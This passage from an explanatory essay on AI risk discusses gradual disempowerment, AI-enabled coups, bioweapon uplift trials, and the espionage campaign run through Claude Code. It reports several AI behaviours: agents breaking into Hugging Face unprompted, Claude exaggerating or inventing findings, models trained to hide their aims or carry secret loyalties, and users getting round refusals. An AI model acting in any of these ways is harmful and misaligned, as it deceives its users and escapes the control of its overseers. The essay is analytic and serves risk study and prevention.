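*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) appeared in Axios in late November, after all of these changes. More than two dozen sources described companies whose unreleased models were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The sources said many employees no longer believed that such models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

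The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so the article can't establish how common the doubts are. Its date still makes it valuable, because if one of these models later did serious harm, the companies could not say that nobody had foreseen it.

The same article contains evidence of restraint, since the companies had not released these models. OpenAI told Mills that its new requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic also pointed out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since nearly all the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

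The argument "nobody wants it, so it won't happen" rests on four premises, which these companies meet to different degrees. They have a good deal of foresight, and each has the power to stop its own work, though not its rivals'. It is much less certain that they have enough reason to stop, or that they would stop in time. If one company stops for good, its customers and staff may move to those that carry on, and selection among firms would then favour the less careful.

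### The structural view

People often sort the risks of AI into misuse and accidental system failures. In 2019 the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that these categories are incomplete, and proposed also examining how AI shapes the often competitive environment around it and how that environment shapes AI. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* summarises this structural perspective.

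A developer that shortens its tests because a rival is about to launch is responding to its environment. AI can also change the environment in which others act. For example, an AI system that can find hidden missile launchers could leave a rival state unsure that it could strike back after an attack. The rival would then have a reason to strike first, even if the system works perfectly and its owner wants it only for defence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether a technology makes it harder to tell attackers from defenders, whether it creates a trade-off between private gain and public harm, and whether it makes a competition look winner-take-all.

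A rough way to apply this view is to imagine different people in the same positions. If another family had lived in Ruth's house, the valley would still have had its smog. If most chief executives in Anthropic's position would also have dropped the promise to pause, replacing the chief executive would achieve little, and the remedy has to change what the companies gain or lose. If many would have kept it, the decision itself deserves more attention. Structure is therefore a way of looking at a risk, and it can also help explain accidents and misuse.

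Amodei's later proposals are mostly structural. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the principles that Amodei suggests for new laws. One is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which would make it easier for each company to trust that its rivals were being careful. Another is a speed limit to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, which would reduce what a company could gain by moving fast alone. OpenAI has begun a voluntary version of the first idea, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work inside the company by METR and three other organisations. Voluntary access can reassure rivals while it lasts, but the company can end it.

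### Whether "unintended" lets people off

Some critics think that words such as "accident" and "unintended" excuse people who knew the risk. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that if developers cause a catastrophe, they should have known better, and some of them almost certainly did. He says good intentions don't excuse them, and "a known side-effect is not an accident". He also worries that the word "accident" makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

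Several other researchers replied that people often get blamed for accidents. Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah thought Krueger had it backwards, at least for products. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or company is at fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. Olivier Coutu sided with Krueger, saying that road-safety specialists are giving up the word "accident" because it sounds like an excuse.

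Byrnes also defended the distinction between disasters that developers want and ones they don't. He argued that many people who hear about AI catastrophe assume a villain must be behind it, even after repeated correction, and need some way to tell the two kinds of disaster apart. When another participant suggested the word "recklessness", Rob Bensinger answered that researchers would find no reckless feelings in themselves and conclude that the warning was about somebody else.

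In *Unintended by Design*, Parvin and Pollock (2020) examine how people use the phrase "unintended consequences" in conversation. In their example, an enthusiast for city sensors hears a colleague's worries about surveillance and hacking, replies that there are always unintended consequences, and considers the matter closed. Without denying the problems, he treats them as outside his job. Parvin and Pollock call this the "angel trick", after an angel who only follows God's orders and claims no power over anything else. It looks like modesty but leaves the harm to someone else. They share de Zwart's complaint about the word "unintended", and add that designers readily claim credit for side effects that turn out well.

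Much of this disagreement is about connotations. Someone can be badly at fault for an outcome that nobody intended. In criminal cases, American courts commonly distinguish acting on purpose from acting knowingly, recklessly (ignoring a risk one is aware of) or negligently (missing a risk one should have noticed). An AI company that releases a model its own staff think unsafe might be reckless even if everyone there hopes for the best. Krueger is right that simply calling the result an "accident" hides this, but Byrnes is right that dropping the distinction between intended and unintended harm would make it harder to explain how a disaster can happen without anyone intending it.

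The angel trick is harder to judge when a company says it can't slow down alone. If the payoffs are those of the first game, the company is telling the truth about what it would lose by being cautious. But it can do other things without waiting for its rivals, such as letting inspectors in or supporting a law that would bind everyone, including itself. If it blames its rivals for the race while lobbying against such a law, it has much less of an excuse.

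## The argument that people could lose control of society gradually

Even if every AI company tested its products carefully, those products could slowly leave people with little influence over their own economies and governments. Some researchers think this could happen through millions of ordinary decisions, each sensible for whoever makes it, without any attack, accident or AI system that seeks power. The result would be a catastrophe that nobody intended. But nobody has yet observed a society losing control in this way, so the argument depends on every step of its reasoning being right.

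### The production web

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible for them. One category covers harms for which no single company, government or movement is mainly responsible, such as the flash crash. To show how much worse such a harm could be, they tell a fictional story, "The Production Web", which has four steps:

1. AI proves useful. Companies buy software that advises managers, and it works so well that the managers let it run their staff directly. Other software takes over engineering. Goods get cheaper, most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay, and life improves in almost every country.
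2. Competition makes firms hand over control. Firms that insist on keeping people in charge are slower and more expensive, and they close. Automated firms also prefer to trade with each other. A factory that needs steel by noon will buy it from a supplier whose software answers in a second, not from one whose manager is at lunch.
3. People fail to agree on limits. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs.
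4. The economy no longer has a reason to protect people. Automated firms in materials, construction, power, freight and manufacturing supply everything the others need. They can do without human workers and customers, and they use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

The automated companies count as actors. Their goals are a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human executives. None of the companies aims to hurt anyone.

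The handover of company management to AI is the easiest step to believe. It could happen without anyone's foresight, because firms that kept slower human managers would go out of business. Alchian similarly argued that profitable firms survive in a market whatever their owners intend. The handover does require that AI run companies better and more cheaply than people do, and that customers not mind.

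Critch and Russell illustrate the failure to agree on limits with the oil and tobacco industries, which people built and then found very hard to regulate. These industries are good examples of delay but weaker examples of permanent failure, because smoking fell a long way in many rich countries once governments taxed and restricted it. Executives in both industries also lobbied to protect their profits, so some of the harm was a side effect that people foresaw and accepted.

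The last step has no precedent, because every economy so far has relied on people as workers and customers. Critch and Russell's closest comparison is an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poisons swimmers as a by-product.

### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They ask why economies, states and cultures have served people even as well as they have. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and his colleagues think it has mattered more that the systems couldn't run without people.

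Farmers, drivers and baristas supply your coffee because they want to earn money, and you can buy it because somebody pays for your work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to harder ones. If AI can do the harder tasks too, most people could lose their wages and, with them, their influence over what the economy produces.

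States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to build schools, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI-controlled weapons replaced the police, the dictator might no longer face that risk.

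Cultures have needed people to pass them on, so beliefs that ruined their followers tended to disappear. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and died out. A crusade and the Inquisition were a large part of the reason. If AI systems come to write and spread most stories and opinions, a belief could thrive even while harming its human followers.

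Kulveit and colleagues say the outcome could be mild or severe. In relative disempowerment, people would live comfortably but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to get food, housing or basic freedoms.

History supports part of this argument. Duvenaud points out that even the worst governments have killed only a minority of their people, because "life can only get so bad when you're needed". But life was still very bad for the people enslaved in the American South, even though plantation owners needed them. Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can refuse to work, leave or fight back, and they have often had to win those freedoms first. If people stopped being needed, they would lose one source of protection, but laws and political movements have protected them too.

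### A state that stops living on wages

Taxes make the argument about states easier to test. A hypothetical government collects 100 units of revenue a year. At first, 60 come from taxes on wages, 15 from taxes on company profits and 25 from elsewhere. Then AI replaces most workers. Taxes on wages now bring in 10 and taxes on profits bring in 65, and five AI companies pay nearly all of the tax on profits.

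The finance minister has 2 units to spend and is considering two projects. One is a training scheme that would raise wages by 5 percent. The other is a set of power lines for data centres that would raise profits by 5 percent.

| Project costing 2 units | Extra revenue when wages bring in 60 | Extra revenue when wages bring in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training scheme | 3 | 0.5 |
| Power lines | 0.75 | 3.25 |

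Before automation, only the training scheme pays for itself, and afterwards only the power lines do. The power to threaten the government shifts in the same way, from workers to AI companies. If a tenth of the workforce went on strike for a year, the government would lose 6 units before automation but 1 afterwards. If one of the five AI companies moved abroad after automation, the government would lose about 13.

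The minister therefore has more reason to please the owners of five companies, and their suppliers of electricity and chips, than to please several million former workers. This is true even of an honest minister who wants to pay for hospitals.

The calculation leaves out votes, which the minister needs as much as before if elections are fair. It also assumes that revenue stays at 100, which might not happen. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) puts tax at about a third of what it costs to employ someone. If an AI agent does the same job, the value becomes profit or capital gains, which governments tax far less. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models this for the European Union. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12 percent but shifts income towards lightly taxed capital, and automating public services as well makes them harder to fund in all but two member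 states. The model assumes full employment, so it may understate the problem.

Oil states provide the main historical evidence. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil and needs little tax from its citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both governments have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs and services while giving citizens little political power, which looks more like relative disempowerment than absolute disempowerment.

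Researchers also dispute whether oil causes the lack of democracy. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to hinder democracy. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. A democracy that comes to live on AI profits might also stay democratic, particularly if it writes the rules for sharing those profits while it still depends on its workers.

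### How one failure could lead to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture may not correct each other. Voters could respond to the tax problem by making the state share the profits. But if citizens live on payments from the state, it gains power over them, and they lose the power that came from paying its taxes. Protecting people's incomes then depends entirely on keeping the government answerable to them, just when it needs them less. Similarly, a state that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains more control over what they believe.

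Influence can also spread harm from one system to another. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape laws and public attitudes. AI companies that profit from replacing workers would have a reason to do the same, and if they succeeded, they would have more money to spend on further influence.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique, Tom Davidson asks why the three systems wouldn't instead keep each other serving people, since they start out doing so fairly well. Rich citizens could pay for the culture they want and elect governments that protect their wealth. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the feedback could easily go the other way. That is true, but it doesn't show which way the feedback will go. Feedback makes a change larger once it has begun, so the argument still depends on people losing real power in at least one of the systems.

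### People would still own property

Davidson thinks the economic step of the argument fails. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the AI, and they can have capable AI systems invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own wages, governments could tax those wages and give the money to people. Davidson thinks the likely result is extreme inequality, with some people still firmly in charge.

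Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so this answer again depends entirely on the state. A co-author added that wages limit the damage from a single loss, because a worker whose savings vanish can earn more money, while a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry.

Duvenaud also doubts that owners keep up with new sources of wealth. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned most of the land and had all the political connections. They could see what the factory owners were doing but still missed most of the new wealth. Duvenaud noted that in 2025 ordinary people could not buy shares in private AI companies such as Anthropic. A critic in the discussion of Davidson's essay answered that rules against buying such shares would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they would mostly help rich investors.

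Owners could also keep their property and still be priced out. Duvenaud expects a long period of luxury, followed by competition with machines for land or energy. A family whose income doubles is worse off if the price of the land it lives on rises tenfold. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that people would surely have reserved part of the Earth for themselves by then, which would use almost none of the resources of a civilisation spreading into space. Duvenaud asked who could make such a promise on everyone's behalf. He conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small share of the income.

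That concession matters because a small share of an enormous economy could support everyone very well. The case for absolute disempowerment is therefore much weaker than the case for relative disempowerment.

### They would also still vote

People can vote whether or not they have a job, and governments spend heavily on pensioners partly because pensioners vote. However, pensioners spent decades working, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to receive one themselves. So although pensioners can do well without working, it doesn't follow that almost everybody could.

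Duvenaud expects elections to continue but to matter less. Voters could keep choosing parties that promise to protect human jobs, but each party could find once in office that keeping the promise would make the country fall behind its rivals. People who live on state payments might campaign full-time for a larger share, and governments might restrict protest to keep order. This is speculation, though governments do face pressure from international competition.

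A title can outlast the power that came with it. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, which still collects money in the King's name. Medieval kings could spend the customs that its predecessors collected, but today's king has almost no say over the money. A reader of the exchange objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave way with those examples in mind. The history of monarchy therefore supports the idea that formal power can become empty, but not the idea that nobody would resist.

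### Somebody would notice

Critics also doubt that people would accept a gradual loss of control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, such as protest. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. The European Union's labour protections could also lead it down a different path from the United States.

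This is a fair criticism of any account in which a whole society moves towards disaster without resisting. But resistance doesn't always succeed. The machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. They also lived at a time when employers and armies needed people. If AI did the work and the policing, a strike would do employers little harm and a riot would be easier to put down.

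Davidson also argues that a gradual loss of control would give people years to study the problem, with AI to help them, whereas a sudden takeover might be over before anyone could respond. He therefore thinks much of the work on it can wait.

Duvenaud answers that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it. Many people saw the First World War approaching, and every household in the smoggy valley knew that the stoves caused the smog. Kulveit and colleagues add that a country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that don't. How serious this problem is depends on how many actors have to agree. Davidson thinks a few states and companies would matter most and would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, as in the repeated version of the two-company race.

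Waiting also makes people less able to respond, which Davidson understates. A government can fairly easily bring back human judges or tax inspectors a year after replacing them, but not after thirty years in which nobody has trained for those jobs.

### Would honest AI advisers warn them?

Suppose everyone had an AI adviser that was truthful and put its user's interests first. It could warn a voter that a law would weaken elections, or a president that nobody controlled the generals' new software. Davidson thinks leaders with such advisers would be unlikely to lose power by accident. Duvenaud calls good advice the "biggest reason for hope".

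He gives two reasons why it might not be enough. Good advice doesn't make rivals cooperate, and governments may not allow it, since few would let citizens have an AI that was excellent at organising protests against them. A co-author also pointed out that leaders already choose bad advisers when good ones are available.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some current data on what users prefer. The researchers used an automated system to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' theories that they were being persecuted. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word, which some later regretted.

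Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. These cases also got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. If companies train their models on such ratings, they may make the honest adviser less likely, as OpenAI did when it trained ChatGPT on users' approval.

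These results come from one company's product, and they mostly measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm. The rise could be due to a change in which users leave ratings. Two of the study's authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they say that the two problems differ. A person who relies too much on a chatbot can stop using it, whereas in the larger scenario people lose the jobs and offices through which they influence society. The study is a reason not to assume that the market will supply honest advisers, but it isn't evidence that society is losing control.

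People can take advice from AI, or even hand decisions over to it, without losing control, as long as they can still change their minds afterwards. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient, for example, can keep control of their treatment without directing the surgeon's hands. Davidson goes further and says it could be a grave mistake not to let well-aligned AI make decisions that it would make better than people.

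### Misaligned AI, or a small elite

Davidson mainly objects that the convincing versions of the scenario turn into more familiar ones. Either the AI systems are misaligned, and the danger comes from handing power to systems that don't serve the people they work for, or they are aligned, and power ends up with the few people who own and direct them. Davidson considers it coherent that everyone could lose power despite aligned AI, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either of the other outcomes. He can't see how presidents and chief executives would lose control if their AI systems told them the truth and did what they wanted.

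Kulveit replied that it depends on whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's AI serves the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship. If it serves the institution, officials may end up approving whatever the AI recommends, and no particular person has real power. He thinks the leaders of states and large companies already serve those organisations more than they direct them. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't notice the problem and change the AI's goals, and the exchange doesn't fully answer this.

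A co-author suggested that powerful people might knowingly accept losing control. Someone might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI take over afterwards. Others would then have to make similar bargains to keep up. The co-author also thought safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competitors would use unsafe AI even if they knew how to build safe AI.

There isn't yet enough evidence to settle this, but Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that *everyone* would lose power. It is weaker against the claim that nobody would have intended the outcome. Davidson accepts that an elite could end up with all the power without trying to seize it, by letting markets and politics take their course. For most people, the result could be as bad as a coup. The outcome would be an unanticipated consequence for owners who never thought about it, and a foreseen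 side effect for those who saw it coming and carried on. Once they began to defend the arrangement to stay in power, they would intend it.

Duvenaud himself expects people to lose some influence gradually, and then AI systems or a small group to take over faster. He thinks this is more likely than a purely gradual loss of control. The takeover would be easier because people would already have lost touch with how the state worked. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud estimates a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be lost by 2100. That figure isn't based on a calculation, and it covers more than the gradual scenario.

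### What early signs would look like

If the argument is right, some changes should appear long before anyone goes hungry. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking wages, automated business decisions, AI-made culture and the role of AI in government. Given the tax example, public spending may be worth tracking as well. Any of these could also change for harmless reasons.

| What to measure | Worrying change | Harmless explanation to rule out |
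|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | It falls for years while output grows | More people are living on savings and investments they chose to build up |
| Large business decisions | AI systems make most of them and nobody reviews the results | People set firm limits and check a sample |
| Public spending | Schools and health care lose money after AI profits replace wages as the main source of tax | There are fewer children, or treatment has become cheaper |
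| Lawmaking | Governments drop popular limits on AI after companies lobby against them | The limits did not work |
| Popular culture | AI systems make most of it and also choose what people see | People can easily find something else and don't want to |

Labour's share of American income has long been stable, which is evidence that the economic step is not yet far advanced. A fall in that share would not prove that people were losing control of society, since they could become less important as workers and still keep their political power. Several of these changes happening together, in countries with different politics, would be much more worrying than any one of them.

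Even then, the loss might not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. Statistics on wages or laws can't establish whether they could get it back, but an organisation can test this on a small scale. For example, a town council that uses AI to decide benefit claims could have its staff handle one week's claims without it every year. If they can't manage, the council will find out while some of them still remember how to do the job and can train the others.

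## Attacks and seizures of power, which need someone to intend them

People could gradually lose control of a society without anyone plotting it, but terrorist attacks and coups happen only if someone intends them. Some people may want such disasters. If one person in ten million wanted to kill as many people as possible, an AI product with a billion users would have about a hundred of them. Wanting a catastrophe isn't enough to cause one, though, as a Japanese sect found in the 1990s.

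### A sect that wanted mass death

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Asahara predicted the end of the world and later decided that his followers should hasten it. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan and was spending millions of dollars on weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the sect's biological programme, drawing on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. The interviews come from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study by Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and their colleagues.

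In 1990 the sect spent heavily on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Asahara then ordered his followers to produce biological weapons. Over the next few years they released large quantities of material that they hoped would poison people or give them anthrax. As far as anyone knows, it harmed no one, including the members who were accidentally exposed to it.

The sect had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. Its attack on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. This was far short of the apocalypse Asahara wanted. The sect had made the sarin in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and the result was impure.

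Bleek thinks the biological attacks probably failed because the sect never had a dangerous strain of either organism it tried to use. Even with one, it would have faced several other obstacles. The head of the programme had done doctoral work in virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig's presentation of his team's findings: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." Researchers call this tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily write down.

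In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) concluded that biological attacks on this scale may be much harder than many people had claimed, since a rich and dedicated group had failed. Asahara, the sect's leader, even suspected that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek is more cautious, because the sect made so many mistakes that a more careful group might do better.

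The police could have stopped the sect earlier. It had been killing people for six years by the time it attacked the underground. After one of the failed releases, neighbours complained about the smell and officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the underground attack.

### Whether AI can replace missing skill

If a lack of skill limited Aum, an AI that supplied that skill could make such groups more dangerous. By early 2025, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, although answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

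Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spend eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. All the participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

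| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of how many would finish the core tasks | 12% | 27% |
| People who finished the core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| People who succeeded at growing cells, one of those tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Only nine people finished the core tasks, five without AI and four with it. The groups differed more in how well they grew cells, but this could still be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what careful work looks like.

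The AI group did get further through the tasks, and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

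AI makes a much larger difference when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Almost 90 percent of them said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

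These results are compatible, because a project with several difficult steps is limited by the ones AI doesn't help with. Suppose a project has four steps and a group has a 50 percent chance of managing each. Its chance of managing all four is 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. If AI raises the chance at one step to 70 percent, the overall chance rises only to about 9 percent. If AI raises the chance at all four steps to 70 percent, the overall chance rises to 24 percent.

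The laboratory trial is out of date, since the models of late 2026 are far more capable. It also tested beginners, while Aum had a trained virologist and a doctor. AI may help trained people more because they can tell when its advice is wrong. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real group would have to obtain without attracting attention.

### Spies who gave Claude most of the work

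Hacking requires no laboratory, so an AI agent can do much more of the work. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

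People chose the targets and approved the main decisions. Claude looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted through the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the practical work. In one example, it worked for two to six hours and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations, provided they can rely on what the AI tells them. These spies had to check everything because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up.

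Anthropic detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it found, warned organisations the spies had targeted and worked with the authorities. Anthropic could cut the spies off because it controls the computers Claude runs on, but it couldn't undo the thefts. There was also evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams.

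Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces they would need to check its account, and some doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic said. Anthropic also didn't explain how it had identified the group or what its percentages measured. It has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders need AI such as Claude, but it also described how unreliable Claude had been and how its safeguards had failed.

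Claude counts as an actor here, but the spies had lied to it about who they were and what the work was for, so according to Anthropic it wasn't aiming at espionage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ten months later did similar things without any person wanting them to. The victim of a break-in may not be able to tell whether a person intended it, and at first Hugging Face couldn't.

### The people a coup needs

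AI could also reduce the number of people needed to seize power. Tom Davidson, who criticised the argument about gradual disempowerment, makes this case with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Like Kulveit and colleagues, they start from the fact that even dictators need the cooperation of people who may refuse it.

They give the example of the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals helped cause a public outcry, and Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor. Soldiers' refusals can have a more direct effect. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail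 Gorbachev collapsed within days.

An invented example shows how much the number of helpers matters. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has a 90 percent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal may encourage others, and a coup that seems to be winning may attract support. A machine that obeys its owner would not be influenced by others' refusals or by signs that the coup was winning.

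Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could replace willing helpers. The most obvious is for a leader to fill the army or civil service with AI systems that openly obey that leader. A president might insist on this as commander-in-chief during a crisis, when there is little time to argue about what the systems should do if an order is illegal.

The head of an AI company might also have a model trained to be secretly loyal to him or her while appearing to serve its users. If that model helped to build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army could eventually be using systems loyal to the company head. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, though Davidson and his co-authors say this deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025.

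In the third way, a few people with sole access to an extremely capable AI could use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into military systems. This requires no AI in the army, and they could do it without employing thousands of experts who might alert the public.

This argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in such fields, and much of it assumes that governments will give such systems important jobs. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* (2026) argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company initially considered too dangerous to release, has already reduced the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. That may be right, but disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it.

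AI could also make coups harder. A soldier may be frightened or bribed into obeying an illegal order, but a well-trained AI system might refuse it every time. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and to let outsiders check it for secret loyalties. They also want armies to buy AI from several suppliers and to prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to take over a country. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, so it matters that governments adopt them before anyone has a clear chance to seize power.

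### Harm that one person intends and others make possible

Someone has to intend an attack or a coup, but many of the people who make it possible may not.

| Case | Who intended the harm, or would | Who helped without intending it, or could |
|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Asahara and about a dozen close followers | Ordinary members who staffed the weapons workshops, often without knowing what they were for |
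| The 2025 espionage campaign | The spies and their employers | Anthropic, which supplied Claude |
| An AI-enabled coup | A president, a general or the head of an AI company | Officials who bought obedient AI to save money or keep up with a rival state |

AI companies foresee some misuse as a side effect. Anthropic has a team to catch it and published another report on misuse in September 2026. The company may not have expected this campaign, but it knew some customers would try to misuse Claude and thought the benefits were worth the risk.

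How much a company can do afterwards depends on who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within a day because it controlled every copy. A company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model, and it has no accounts to ban. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that people who steal the weights are effectively in the developer's position, since they can retrain the model to suit themselves. A company that neglects security to save time in a race may therefore help an attacker it doesn't know about.

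A plot can also lead to a disaster that the plotter didn't want. One commenter in the online discussion *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power must trust it with that power, and can't easily keep other people around to control it. If the AI had hidden aims, it could then take over for itself, and the coup's leader would lose power along with everyone else.

### When a more obedient AI is easier to misuse

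Alignment research should reduce the danger of an AI takeover, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some of it could also make misuse easier, because nobody can carry out a complicated plan with an AI that doesn't reliably follow instructions. The espionage campaign is a small example, since Claude's invented findings slowed the spies down. Training that made Claude more honest would have helped them as well as its legitimate customers.

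Companies try to prevent this by also training models to refuse harmful requests. But users keep finding ways around the refusals, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove them cheaply. People can use alignment methods to give a model new goals. For example, a method that makes a model more honest by adjusting its internal workings can make it less honest if someone reverses the adjustment. Many researchers want AI to accept correction from the people in charge of it, but such an AI might also accept changes from a dictator or someone who steals it.

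The two philosophers don't think the conflict is inevitable. An AI that served everyone's interests, even under pressure, would be hard to turn against anyone. They recommend more work on robustness, which means keeping an AI's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it. Another promising approach is AI control, a set of methods for limiting the damage an AI could do even if its aims were bad. They also want developers to test what their own staff or a thief could do with a model, as well as what ordinary users could do.

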